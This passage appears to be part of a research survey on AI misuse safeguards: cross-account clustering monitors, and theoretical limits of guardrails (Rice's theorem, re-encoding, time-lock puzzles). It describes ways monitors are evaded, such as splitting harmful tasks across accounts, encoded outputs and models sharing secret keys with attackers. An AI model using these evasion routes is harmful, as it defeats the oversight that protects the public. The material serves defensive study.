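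A language model reviews the request only if it looks moderately suspicious or if its cluster has accumulated several suspicious entries. The model reads the request together with the most suspicious earlier ones, even if they came from other accounts. About 99% of requests have almost no extra delay.

To test the system, the researchers hid cyberattacks, each spread over many accounts, among 10 or 100 times as many benign conversations. With 10 times as many, the clustering monitor caught 81% to 87% of the attacks and refused 2.4% to 3.1% of benign conversations, while a standard monitor caught 75% and refused 2.7%. With 100 times as many, and 1.5% of benign conversations refused, the clustering monitor caught 66% of the attacks and the standard monitor caught 55%. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests, so some attackers may have completed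 part of the work first.

In this test, a sample with 272 harmful conversations had 27,200 benign ones, so refusing 1.5% of the benign conversations wrongly blocked about 400. Harmful conversations would probably be much rarer in real traffic. Brown and colleagues state that their monitor helps against distributed misuse but doesn't solve it, and that it works best when the parts of an attack leave enough related evidence.

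They also had six testers attack the system for two months with full access to its scores and clusters. The testers found that one task could end up in several neighbouring clusters, so the researchers changed the system to consider related clusters together. Clustering also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt across accounts.

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses no account information. (Its first author, Bowen Sun, is also the first author of the paper on hidden pooling.) The system keeps one memory for all traffic and compares each new request with earlier ones in two ways. It first compares their literal meaning using one embedding, and if an earlier request is almost identical, it repeats the decision it made then. Otherwise it uses a second embedding, trained to place pieces of the same harmful task close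 together even when they concern different subjects, and blocks the new request if any earlier one is close enough.

TwinGate blocked at least one piece of more than 76% of the harmful tasks that were not in its training data, with a false-block rate below 0.2%. In one test, it intervened on average at the second or third request from a user splitting up a task. Attackers who adapted to the system succeeded in at most 18% of cases, compared with about 99% without a defence.

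These results look far better than those in the table above, but the benign traffic was different. TwinGate's test included many users with unrelated questions and many with harmless multi-part tasks, but no strangers who wanted the same pieces as the splitter. If one reader asks about a marked clue and another asks about a different one, a system trained to connect the clues may block the second reader. When the paper on hidden pooling adapted TwinGate to traffic with matched benign requests, the settings that met the 1% limit on those requests blocked 43% to 63% of ordinary traffic. The adaptation was faulty because it gave TwinGate less than 5% of a typical request to read, but correcting this still produced no setting that was both usable and effective.

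In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate finding related requests from judging them. In their harmless example, someone splits a robotics project into questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. An ordinary search by meaning might not connect these questions, so the researchers trained a small model to retrieve requests that serve the same purpose. A language model then judges the current request together with the retrieved ones.

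One such model, used as the judge, recognised 52% of harmful requests with one retrieved request and 74% with five. About 91% of its alarms were correct in both cases, but harmful tasks were much more common in the test than they would be in live traffic.

Large amounts of unrelated traffic barely reduced search accuracy. Among 50,000 WildChat queries, the top search result belonged to the same task about 96% of the time. This rate fell to 77% when the researchers added five similar-looking requests from other tasks for each query. With further competing tasks, the rate for harmful queries was 51% to 62% across the search models, much lower than for benign ones. Liao and colleagues conclude that lookalike requests, more than the volume of traffic, are the main difficulty. They present the method as a way to select cases for review, not as a complete defence.

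The optimistic and pessimistic results are therefore compatible. Searching across accounts works when the related requests are suspicious in themselves because few other people make them, but it fails when many unrelated people ask for the same pieces of a task. Nobody has published how many ordinary users ask for the pieces of real harmful tasks, so it is unclear which case is more common.

### Linking accounts and its costs

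Sun and colleagues list several ways to obtain information that the requests don't contain. The most direct is to check identities. If the service could reliably connect every account to one person, it could keep a separate risk total for each person. It could then stop someone working alone from splitting a task across accounts, without adding strangers' requests together. Two people who pool their answers would still have separate totals.

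Identity checks exclude people without suitable documents and deter those with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as someone asking about an illness or an abusive partner. They also create a database that others may steal. Someone other than the owner may also be using a verified account. Anthropic reports that some misuse involves credentials stolen from business customers, which is hard to detect without monitoring for abnormal behaviour.

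A service could also charge a fee for new accounts or limit their access until they have built up a history. If each account costs $20, a splitter who uses a new one for each of four pieces pays $80, which would hardly deter anyone planning a serious crime. If every retry also requires a new account, sixteen attempts at each piece would cost $1,280. Fees and rate limits help mainly by limiting retries, but this alone does not remove the 17.5% loss that applies when the service cannot recognise ordinary users. They also burden honest newcomers, who may not be able to afford the fee or wait for full access.

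Vetting legitimate users addresses that problem more directly. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes a Cyber Verification Program for organisations whose security work may trigger the company's safeguards. Once the service has verified these organisations, it can be stricter with unknown accounts that make the same requests. This moves the traffic closer to the favourable case, in which benign requests come from stable groups. Independent researchers and students would probably find it harder to qualify than companies would.

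Privacy-preserving credentials could reduce the conflict between linking a person's requests and keeping that person anonymous. An issuer would check each person once and give them a cryptographic token. A service could then recognise the same holder again without learning their name, and keep one ledger per holder. However, people could lend or sell their tokens, and the system would depend on the issuer giving each person only one.

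None of this connects requests that go to different companies. If someone gets two pieces from one provider and two from another, each provider has an incomplete record even with perfect identity checks. Providers could share warnings about suspected accounts, which would reveal fairly little about users, but someone whose split-up requests all look ordinary might never trigger a warning. Sharing the requests themselves would let providers combine the pieces, but it would reveal much more. It would also put more strangers' requests in the same record, so unless the companies could also link identities, they would turn away more ordinary users for the same protection. Someone who runs a downloaded model for one of the pieces leaves no record of that piece with any provider.

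### How long to keep the records

A service can link requests over time only if it stores them, and how long it stores them is also part of the unit of account. If it deletes each request after 30 days, pieces of a task sent on day 1 and day 40 will never appear in the same record.

Storage can impose a much shorter limit. TwinGate could hold about 6 million requests on one graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory, which is 100 minutes of traffic at 1,000 requests a second. More hardware extends this, and the system can merge similar old entries to save space. When the researchers placed the pieces of each task as far apart as possible, TwinGate still performed well with room for 25% of the traffic, but its performance began to decline at 15%.

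Longer retention also reduces privacy. Liao and colleagues list consent, access control and auditing among the problems a provider would have to solve before searching users' histories. Storing embeddings instead of the text reduces the exposure, but an embedding still contains information about what the person asked.

Anthropic faced this objection after it introduced 30-day retention with Fable 5. According to an Anthropic support page, the policy took effect on 9 June 2026 and changed the terms only for organisations with a zero data retention arrangement. The company already kept conversations from its consumer plans. Many of the affected customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that required retention.

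Anthropic designed the resulting compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with more than 100 customers. The conversations stay in the customer's cloud, under the customer's own encryption keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of them for signs of stolen credentials or serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological or cyber weapons.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, explains that when the system finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. This report contains no prompts or responses. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider can't read the conversations, and nobody uses them to train models. The system can also flag agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database.

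In exchange for this privacy, customers cover the storage costs and, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out, have to staff the alert queue themselves. Using their own staff may improve the reviews, since an employee who knows the company can tell more easily than an outsider whether four related requests belong to an approved project.

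This arrangement most naturally adds together all the requests from one customer organisation. That works well when an employee spreads a task over several sessions, or a thief uses several of the company's accounts. An organisation also knows its own staff, so it can recognise ordinary users better than the provider of a public chatbot can. But if someone spreads a task over two organisations, the pieces are in separate stores, and Anthropic's announcement describes no way to connect them. Alerts that go only to the customer are also of little use if the people running the organisation are responsible for the misuse.

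## The argument that judging outputs by meaning is undecidable

The monitors in the last section failed mainly because the service couldn't tell which requests belonged together. Glukhov and colleagues argued in 2023 that guardrails have a more basic problem even with a single output, because no algorithm can always judge correctly whether an output is permissible if that depends on what the output means. Their argument rests on a result from the 1930s about the limits of computers.

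### Questions that no algorithm can answer

A *decision problem* is a yes-or-no question about an input, such as "does this text contain the word 'bread'?" It is *decidable* if some algorithm halts with the right answer on every input, however long that takes.

Only questions with infinitely many possible inputs can be undecidable. If there are finitely many, a table with the right answer for each input counts as an algorithm, even if nobody knows what those answers are.

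The most famous undecidable question is the *halting problem*, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, explains why the obvious methods fail. One could run the program and wait, but a program still running after a million steps may stop at the next one. One could also check whether the computer ever returns exactly to an earlier state, since it would then repeat itself forever. But on an idealised computer with unlimited memory, a program that keeps writing zeros runs forever without repeating a state.

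Deciding whether a program will ever stop can also require solving a hard mathematical problem. A program that searches all whole numbers for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem will never stop, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove it.

Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that cleverer methods must fail too. Suppose a program called HALTS always gives the right answer. A programmer could then write another program, CONTRARY, that runs HALTS on CONTRARY's own description. CONTRARY loops forever if HALTS outputs "it stops", and stops if HALTS outputs "it runs forever". HALTS is wrong either way, so no program can always give the right answer.

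Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, applied the same trick to virus detection. A virus is a program that infects other programs with copies of itself. Cohen imagined a program that runs the virus detector on itself, then infects other programs if the detector classifies it as harmless and does nothing if the detector classifies it as a virus.

### A reduction from the halting problem

Ordinary questions about ordinary programs are no easier than questions about strange programs like CONTRARY. A *reduction* proves this by showing that anyone who could answer the ordinary question could also solve the halting problem.

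Suppose the crossword chatbot also writes programs, and its operator wants it never to release a program that prints the prize phrase. Suppose too that a perfect detector, PRINTS, can tell for any program whether running it would ever print the phrase. To find out whether some program $P$ stops, one could then do the following:

1. Change $P$ into a silent version $P'$, which does the same calculations but throws away anything it would have printed. $P'$ stops exactly when $P$ does.
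2. Write a program $Q$ that runs $P'$ and then prints the prize phrase.
3. Ask PRINTS about $Q$.

If $P$ stops, $Q$ reaches its last line and prints the phrase. If $P$ runs forever, $Q$ never gets that far. Therefore

$$\text{HALTS}(P) = \text{PRINTS}(Q)$$

and since HALTS can't exist, PRINTS can't either. The silent version matters because $P$ might print the phrase itself and then run forever, in which case PRINTS would answer "yes" about a program that never stops. Evans takes the same precaution in a proof about viruses, by redirecting everything the program writes to temporary copies of the files.

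*Rice's theorem*, from 1953, generalises this result. Any property that depends only on a program's behaviour, and not on its code, is undecidable if some programs have the property and others lack it. The proof is the same reduction, with "prints the phrase" replaced by the behaviour in question.

The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has more than 100 lines, or questions with a time limit. For example, running a program for 1,000 steps shows whether it prints the phrase within that limit.

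An algorithm can eventually confirm that any harmful program is harmful, but no algorithm can confirm that every safe program is safe. If a program does print the phrase, anyone who runs it for long enough will see this happen. If it doesn't, they may wait forever without learning that it is safe.

### The argument of 2023

Glukhov and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to guardrails, which they call censorship mechanisms. Their argument has four premises:

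1. An output can be a program, or a set of instructions that amounts to one.
2. The policy permits some programs and forbids others because of what they do.
3. The model may output any program at all, with no limit on its length, memory or running time.
4. The filter must give the right answer for every program.

If some algorithm could pick out all the permitted texts, it could also pick out all the permitted programs, because checking whether a text is a program is easy. Rice's theorem rules this out, so no filter can meet the requirement.

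The argument is valid, but Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues sometimes state its conclusion too broadly. *Position* (2024), a later version of their paper, concludes that no algorithm "can universally determine the permissibility of text". The premises support this only for policies that judge programs by their behaviour. Both versions acknowledge that Rice's theorem does not technically apply to real systems, whose outputs and memory are limited. The later version adds that attackers may not be able to find the cases a filter gets wrong, so demanding complete verifiability may be too conservative.

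In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues had already used such a reduction to argue that nobody can guarantee that an AI far more intelligent than humans will stay contained. They imagined a program that runs an arbitrary calculation and harms people once it finishes. Predicting whether this program does harm then means predicting whether the calculation stops. They also had to assume that the AI could run any program.

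The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) argued in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers need to understand particular programs, while the undecidability theorem is about a method that works for all programs. Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Engineers can also make an AI's behaviour easier to verify by designing it not to run arbitrary programs.

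This reply works less well for a guardrail than for an engineer. An engineer who can't verify a program can rewrite it until verification succeeds, but a guardrail has to judge whatever program the model has written for a user. If it can't verify that program, it has to either refuse it or risk allowing a harmful one.

### When an exact guard exists

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, work out exactly when perfect filtering is possible. In their model, a policy is a set of forbidden texts, and a guard is an algorithm that sees the prompt and the output and then blocks or passes the output. They distinguish three properties:

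- A *sound* guard blocks every forbidden output.
- A *permissive* guard passes every permitted output.
- An *exact* guard does both.

A guard can be sound by blocking everything or permissive by passing everything, but it is hard to build one that is both.

The main theorem assumes that the language model is *full*, meaning that every finite text is a possible output for some prompt. In that case, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

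One direction is simple. If an algorithm can decide whether any text is forbidden, the guard can run that algorithm and block accordingly.

For the other direction, suppose someone has an exact guard and wants to know whether a text $w$ is forbidden. They can try every prompt, with every setting of the model's random choices, until the model outputs $w$. This search must end because the model is full. They then give the guard $w$ and the prompt that produced it, and the guard's verdict is the answer. The search and the guard together form an algorithm that decides the policy, so if no such algorithm exists, no exact guard exists either. A more capable guard, such as a language model, wouldn't help, because it would still be an algorithm.

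The theorem also implies that under an undecidable policy, every guard is wrong about infinitely many outputs. If a guard were wrong about only finitely many, a programmer could add a table of corrections and the corrected guard would decide the policy, which is impossible. This argument holds even if nobody knows what the table contains.

A sound guard never passes a forbidden output, so it can only err by blocking permitted outputs, and it must block infinitely many of them. For example, the crossword chatbot could be guaranteed never to release a program that prints the phrase only if it refused infinitely many programs that don't print it.

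Amer and colleagues say that several of their individual results are close to known ones. Hamlen and others proved in 2006 that analysing programs before they run can exactly enforce a property if and only if the property is decidable. The newer paper extends this result to language models and to policies about truth, and carefully states the conditions under which exact enforcement remains possible. These conditions closely match the four premises of the 2023 argument.

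### Outputs as programs

The premise that outputs can be programs is true of a coding assistant. The impossibility holds even if the model isn't full, as long as it can output the programs that a reduction uses, such as $Q$ for every choice of $P$.

Most answers are prose, though, and prose affects the world only through its readers. Amer and colleagues consider an idealised reader who carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. For such a reader, whether a message leads to a harmful action is undecidable. Real people get tired, make mistakes and refuse instructions, and the authors state that this result is "not a theorem about persuasion".

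The problem also arises for outputs that are not programs. A policy that forbids exactly the false sentences of arithmetic is undecidable, by a theorem of Kurt Gödel. But an algorithm can tell the true sentences from the false ones if they may use addition and not multiplication. So some policies about meaning are decidable, but this has to be proved for each policy separately.

A policy can be decidable or undecidable only if it defines exactly which outputs it forbids, and a rule such as "nothing dangerous" doesn't. When two reviewers disagree about whether a chemistry answer is dangerous, the cause is usually the vague rule or missing facts about the user, neither of which involves the halting problem.

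### Policies about behaviour and limits on programs

An operator can avoid undecidability if it judges outputs by their wording. A simple program can check an output for banned phrases in a single pass and enforce that rule exactly. But if the output is itself a program, it can pass the check and still print a banned phrase when run, for example by assembling it from separate letters.

Limiting the programs can also make a policy about behaviour decidable. The table below shows how the results apply to the crossword chatbot and to arithmetic.

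| What the policy forbids | Is an exact guard possible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any output that contains the prize phrase | Yes | One pass through the text is enough |
| Programs that print the phrase within 1,000 steps | Yes | The guard can run them for 1,000 steps |
| Programs that ever print the phrase | No | The guard would solve the halting problem |
| The same, if the guard can calculate from each program's text when it must have stopped | Yes | The guard can run each program to the end |
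| The same, if outputs have a maximum length | Yes, in principle | There are finitely many outputs |
| False sentences of arithmetic | No | Gödel's theorem |
| False sentences of arithmetic with addition only | Yes | An algorithm for them exists |

The row on maximum length describes every real language model. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply there, because a table with a verdict for each possible output would be an exact guard. But nobody could fill in such a table, since 100 different characters allow $10^{2000}$ possible texts of 1,000 characters. Amer and colleagues also prove that for an undecidable policy, no single method can produce the right guard for every maximum length. Such a method would decide the policy, because for any text, one could use it to produce a guard that covers the text's length and then run that guard on the text.

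Limited memory makes the halting problem decidable. Evans gives the example of a computer with 16 kilobytes of memory, which can be in at most $2^{131{,}072}$ different states. If a program on it runs for more steps than that, it must have repeated a state and will never stop. But that number has more than 39,000 digits, so no one could wait that long.

Neither calculation proves that a practical exact guard is impossible. A quicker method may exist for a particular policy and length, and Amer and colleagues state that their results don't show that such a guard would take a lot of computation. An argument about bounded outputs needs different reasons, such as the use of encoded answers or the difficulty of certain computations.

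A limit on running time is the most practical of these restrictions. A program always finishes if its instructions never jump backwards, or if its loops all run a fixed number of times. *The Two Boundaries* (2026), a paper that uses Rice's theorem against judging AI systems by their behaviour, says designers must either restrict what programs can express or accept that the general question is undecidable. The restriction is a minor limitation for a spreadsheet formula but a much greater one for a web server, which should keep running until someone turns it off. Rules about layout or programming style don't help, because programmers can still write the same programs in the approved style.

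### The demand that a filter always be right

The demand for a filter that is never wrong is the easiest of the four premises to give up. The theorem is about how many texts a filter misjudges, not how often those texts occur, so an infinite number of mistakes may still be very rare in use. Amer and colleagues show this by taking a finite set of outputs that makes up more than 99.9% of what the model produces. Their guard passes the permitted members of this set and blocks everything else, so it never passes a forbidden output and wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of outputs. Such a guard exists for every policy, even an undecidable one.

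The construction proves only that the guard exists. To build the guard, someone would have to judge each member of the set correctly, and no algorithm can do this for every possible set. The set would also be enormous, because long answers rarely repeat word for word. Still, the construction shows that undecidability does not imply a minimum error rate.

The programs in the reduction show that some mistakes could be nearly harmless. Each $Q$ contains the prize phrase in its last line, so a cautious guard could block all of them. It would then wrongly block every $Q$ whose first part runs forever, but those programs never print anything, so blocking them would affect almost no one.

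Alfonseca and colleagues also accept approximate answers in practice, with an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive". Evans similarly says that virus detectors could be right nearly all the time. Detector makers have to balance false alarms that annoy customers against viruses that get through.

Attackers make average error rates less reassuring. Suppose that a fraction $\alpha$ of all uses come from attackers, that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability $\sigma$, and that each success causes a loss of at least $\lambda$. If no loss is negative, the expected loss per use is at least

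$$\alpha\,\sigma\,\lambda$$

whatever the average error in ordinary use. If 1 use in 100,000 is an attack, half of the attacks succeed and each success costs a million dollars, the loss is at least $5 per use. This formula holds for decidable policies too. The size of $\sigma$ depends on how easily attackers can find the guard's mistakes, and the theorem gives no information about that.

Experience with viruses suggests that attackers can often evade a guard even when its policy is decidable. Cohen observed in 1984 that any particular virus can be caught by some detector, and that any particular detector can be evaded by some virus. In the simplest case, the detector looks for a certain number in the first line of a file, and the attacker changes the number. Checking for that number is decidable, but it doesn't establish whether the file is a virus. Cohen also suggested raising an alarm when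 rare events pass a threshold, and warned that an attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it.

### Watching a program while it runs

A guard has to predict what a program will do before it runs. Amer and colleagues compare a guard with a *monitor*, which watches the program's actions one at a time and can stop it before any of them. An exact monitor stops the program only when its next action is forbidden, and always does so then.

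For a specified list of harmful actions, such a monitor is easy to describe. Suppose an agent may do anything except send a message to the crossword competition's address. Before each action, the monitor checks whether the action is a message to that address, and stops the agent if it is. No guard could always predict from the agent's program whether it would ever send one, but the monitor doesn't have to. If the agent runs forever without trying to send the message, the monitor never intervenes.

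The general theorem for monitors is analogous to the one for guards. An exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which finite sequences of actions are forbidden. The rule can therefore depend on the agent's earlier actions. For example, a monitor could exactly enforce "no email after the agent has opened a confidential file", because that rule is decidable.

The guarantee holds only if someone specifies the forbidden actions precisely, the monitor sees every action, and the monitor can stop each one in time. The second condition fails if an agent can reach the internet by a route the monitor doesn't cover.

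Monitors lose this advantage when the forbidden action is delivering a text. If the policy on texts is undecidable, the monitor has to judge the text when it is delivered, which puts it in the same position as a guard. Almost all a chatbot does is deliver text, so the positive result is much more useful for agents. Even an agent can do harm through ordinary actions, such as writing a file with harmful contents. A monitor could still catch what someone later does with the file, but usually not if they do it on their own computer.

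This distinction also helps with a disagreement about viruses. Cohen argued that exact detection by behaviour is undecidable too. Under his definition, a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run, counts as a virus when it compiles a new version of itself. Whether a particular use is an attack depends on the compiler's input. Evans sees no theoretical reason why a detector that watches behaviour couldn't be perfect. They can both be right, because Cohen requires the monitor to determine whether an ordinary action is legitimate, while Evans assumes that someone has already defined the malicious behaviour, which he considers the difficult part.

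### A separate argument from Gödel's theorem

Apostol Vassilev, a researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), offers another impossibility proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025). Vassilev argues that some harmful prompts will get past any finite set of guardrails. NIST presents the proof as a reason to keep monitoring and updating AI safeguards instead of treating security as a one-time job.

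The proof concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits". Suppose that for every $n$, a checker could verify such a statement for some forbidden prompt. A short program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepted a proof, and output the corresponding prompt. Writing down $n$ takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits, so for a large $n$ the search program would be shorter than $n$ bits. It would therefore output a prompt that no program that short can output, which is a contradiction.

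This shows that no checker can verify every true statement about how short a program for a prompt can be. But a guardrail only has to determine whether a prompt is forbidden, which is a different question. For example, a policy against every prompt containing the word "bread" forbids infinitely many prompts, so the proof applies to it, yet a simple text search enforces it without error. The theorem therefore does not imply that some prompts evade every policy.

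NIST's advice can still be right. Attackers adapt to fixed defences, as Cohen described, and that is reason enough to keep updating those defences.

### Cutoffs and promises of perfection

An operator who sets a per-request harm cutoff of $C = 0.001$ accepts that it will release some answers that lead to harm and refuse many that don't. The finding that every guard makes mistakes is therefore not an objection to such a cutoff. Nor is it an objection to a cumulative risk budget, which limits total risk without eliminating it.

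A guard can give calibrated probabilities for an undecidable property, so undecidability doesn't rule out a cutoff that depends on them. Calibration requires the probabilities to match the observed frequencies, which is much easier than being certain about each program. If 1 in 1,000 of the programs in the chatbot's traffic print the phrase, a guard that gives every program a probability of 0.001 is perfectly calibrated for that traffic. That guard is still useless, because it gives harmful and safe programs the same probability. Undecidability does limit how well a guard can separate harmful programs from safe ones in every possible case.

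The halting problem is also a small part of the uncertainty in most misuse cases. Even if a guard could predict exactly what a network-scanning program would do, it would still have to estimate whether the user had permission to scan the network. That depends on facts about the user that aren't in the program.

The theorem does rule out a general promise of perfection. A supplier might guarantee that a coding assistant will never write a program that deletes files without permission, and also that it will never refuse to write one that doesn't. If the programs are unrestricted, no engineering can deliver both guarantees. Amer and colleagues recommend that such a requirement state how many errors are acceptable, under what pattern of use and against what kind of attacker. A cutoff or budget with measured error rates can meet a requirement like that.

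They also warn that a sound guard isn't automatically the safe choice. It might block permitted outputs such as a warning, a remedy, or an unfamiliar technique that a security team needs in order to recognise a flaw. They don't claim that any existing filter has withheld such information. This is a reason not to count the loss from a refusal as zero in the formula for $C$.

### A perfect judge of single outputs

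Undecidability and decomposition can each occur without the other. If a policy forbids any output containing the prize phrase, the policy is decidable and a text search is an exact guard. Decomposition still succeeds, because a reader can ask about the four marked clues one at a time and the guard will correctly pass every answer, since none contains the phrase. With the program $Q$, undecidability occurs without decomposition, because $Q$ is a single output and the policy on what programs print is undecidable.

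Glukhov and colleagues also treat the two arguments separately. Rice's theorem applies only to filters that judge meaning, whereas mosaic prompts, their name for split-up requests, can also defeat filters that judge wording. Amer and colleagues exclude combined outputs from their analysis, so their theorem on exact guards is no evidence about whether a service can stop split-up tasks.

An operator could try to apply the theorem to decomposition by treating a whole session as one long output, with a policy that forbids any session containing all four answers. If the answers are fixed words, this policy is decidable, and a capability ledger could enforce it exactly. But the ledger fails if the reader uses four accounts, even though the policy is still decidable.

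More computing power wouldn't help either. A guardrail that could somehow solve the halting problem could determine what any program will ever do. It would judge every output perfectly but still release A, B, C and D to four accounts that belong to the same person.

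## Limits that survive when outputs are bounded

Real outputs have a maximum length, so a table with a verdict for every possible output would in principle be an exact guard, and Rice's theorem does not strictly apply. Two other arguments are meant to hold even for bounded outputs. One concerns codes that the reader of an output may know, and the other concerns guardrails with much less computing power than the model they check.

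### The re-encoding theorem

Glukhov and colleagues published the first argument in 2023, in the same paper as the argument from Rice's theorem. They added it because they wanted a result for outputs of limited length. They start by observing that encrypting a forbidden text does not make it harmless to someone who can decrypt it.

A *reversible code* $g$ replaces every possible text with another possible text, or leaves it unchanged, and never gives two texts the same replacement. An inverse code $g^{-1}$ can therefore recover the original. The theorem has two premises:

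1. If a text $x$ is forbidden, then $g(x)$ is also forbidden whenever the reader knows $g^{-1}$.
2. The model can apply any reversible code that the user describes.

Let $T_n$ be the set of all texts up to the maximum length $n$. If the guardrail reads only the output and cannot tell which codes the reader knows, then

$$\text{permitted texts} = \varnothing \quad\text{or}\quad \text{permitted texts} = T_n$$

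The policy has to forbid everything or allow everything.

A service with four possible outputs shows why. Suppose the outputs are the prize phrase, "Rain tomorrow", "Add salt" and "Good morning", and the policy forbids only the phrase. One code swaps the phrase with "Rain tomorrow" and leaves the other two outputs unchanged. A reader who knows this code and receives "Rain tomorrow" can recover the phrase, so the first premise makes "Rain tomorrow" forbidden. A second code swaps the phrase with "Add salt", and a third swaps it with "Good morning". The reader might know any of these codes, so the guardrail has to forbid all four outputs. The only alternative is to forbid nothing. The same proof works for longer texts because, for any forbidden text and any permitted one, there is a code that swaps them.

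### Where the forbidden content is

Someone has to know the forbidden phrase to write a code in which "Rain tomorrow" stands for it. A reader who has the code already has the phrase, so the output adds almost nothing. If an output were forbidden because such a code might exist, a television station could not broadcast a weather forecast, since some viewer might have the code.

The output can still be informative if the reader has several candidates. Suppose a reader has a list of four possible phrases, each paired with an innocent sentence. The reader can then identify the right phrase from one chatbot sentence, which conveys only $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of information because the words of the phrase are already on the list.

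This reply fails for a general-purpose code. Shorthand, for example, works for any text, and a shorthand manual does not contain the prize phrase. If the chatbot wrote the forbidden phrase in shorthand, a guardrail that could not read shorthand would miss it. Glukhov and colleagues expect attackers to use such codes because attackers usually don't know in advance which outputs the policy permits.

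However, even with general-purpose codes, some outputs may be permitted and others forbidden. Suppose the only code in the world swaps the phrase with "Rain tomorrow" and "Add salt" with "Good morning". The first premise then forbids the phrase and "Rain tomorrow", but "Add salt" and "Good morning" remain permitted because they decode only to each other. The theorem holds only if there are enough codes to connect every forbidden text with every permitted one.

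Practical encryption falls far short of that. A method with a 128-bit key has $2^{128}$ codes, about $3 \times 10^{38}$, so each forbidden text has at most that many disguises among the $10^{2000}$ possible texts of 1,000 characters. An ideal guard could forbid all the disguises and still permit most other texts. A real guard lacks the computing power to try that many keys, but doing so is not logically impossible.

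The theorem also doesn't contradict the result that an exact guard exists for bounded outputs. Amer and colleagues point out that their own policies are fixed sets of texts, whereas here permission depends on what the recipient can decode, which a table of verdicts on texts doesn't record.

### Guards that read the instructions

The model normally learns the code from the user. A guardrail that reads the user's message together with the answer, as an exchange classifier does, may therefore see the request for an encoded answer. It can decode the answer before judging it, or block text it can't read. Blocking would inconvenience programmers who want compressed or encrypted data for ordinary reasons, but most users don't need answers that a guardrail can't read.

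Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not apply to guardrails that use inputs as well as outputs. They respond that the instructions may contain a program, and that running it may be the only way to learn what it does. But if the model can run the program to the end, a guardrail with the same time can run it too.

A narrower result remains. A guardrail that checks only outputs cannot guarantee that they are harmless without information about which codes the reader can decode. This still matters if the model and the reader share a code that never appears in the conversation, for instance because someone tampered with the model's training. A guardrail that also checks the instructions can fail too, if the model can interpret them and the guardrail can't.

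### Filters that are weaker than the model

The second argument addresses that last case. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, asked whether a fast filter can always recognise the prompts that would make a slower, more powerful model produce harmful output. They proved that it can't, under the following assumptions:

- The filter runs for much less time than the model.
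- The filter's designers can try prompts on the model but can't inspect its internal workings.
- The filter must accept nearly all innocent prompts, and there are very many different innocent prompts.
- Time-lock puzzles exist.

A *time-lock puzzle* is a locked message that is quick to create but takes a chosen amount of time to open, even with many computers working in parallel. The best-known kind dates from 1996. The solver takes a number $r$, squares it, keeps the remainder after division by $n$, and repeats this $t$ times to obtain

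$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. The puzzle's creator has a shortcut because $n$ is the product of two primes $p$ and $q$ that only the creator knows. They can replace the exponent $2^t$ with its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$. With $p = 3$, $q = 11$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, the exponent 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 20, so the solution is $2^4 = 16$. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to do all ten squarings. Real puzzles use huge primes and far more squarings. Cryptographers conjecture that no other shortcut exists. A quantum computer could break this kind of puzzle, but newer ones may resist it.

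The theorem states that for any varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for which the filter fails. The harmful prompts are about as quick to produce as the innocent ones, and the model responds to them with harmful output. A filter that runs much faster than the model can barely tell the two sources apart:

$$\bigl|P(\text{block} \mid \text{harmful prompt}) - P(\text{block} \mid \text{innocent prompt})\bigr| \le \eta$$

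Here $\eta$ shrinks as the puzzles get harder, so a filter that blocks 1% of innocent prompts blocks only about 1% of these harmful ones. The puzzle hides the harmful meaning from any filter that lacks the time to solve it.

The theorem covers only filters that run for much less time than the model. *Lecture 18*, Marinov and Fitzgerald's (2026) notes on a lecture Gluch gave at MIT, states the limit for filters that run for less than about $t^{\varepsilon}$ steps when the model runs for about $t$, where $\varepsilon$ is between 0 and 1. If the model takes $10^{12}$ steps and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the theorem covers filters of up to a million steps. A filter with 1% of the model's steps would take $10^{10}$, which is $t^{0.83}$, so the theorem would not cover it. The theorem doesn't specify how large $\varepsilon$ is. It also counts only steps that must happen one after another, so a filter's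 size is an imperfect guide to whether the theorem applies.

Ball and colleagues prove stronger versions in which the model cooperates with the attacker. If the two share a secret key, or the model publishes a key for attackers to use, a filter can fail even when it has more time than the model. Filters that rewrite suspicious prompts instead of blocking them have a similar limit if the hidden meaning survives the kinds of edits they make.

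### Harm that takes longer to work out

An output filter sees both the prompt and the answer. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper, shows that this kind of filter can fail too, even if it runs for longer than the model. There is a model whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones.

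In the proof, the measure of harm is chosen along with the model, and it can take far longer to calculate than the filter has. It represents what eventually happens when someone uses the answer. The paper's example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. A reviewer might need a long time to notice this, or notice only after the company had followed the plan.

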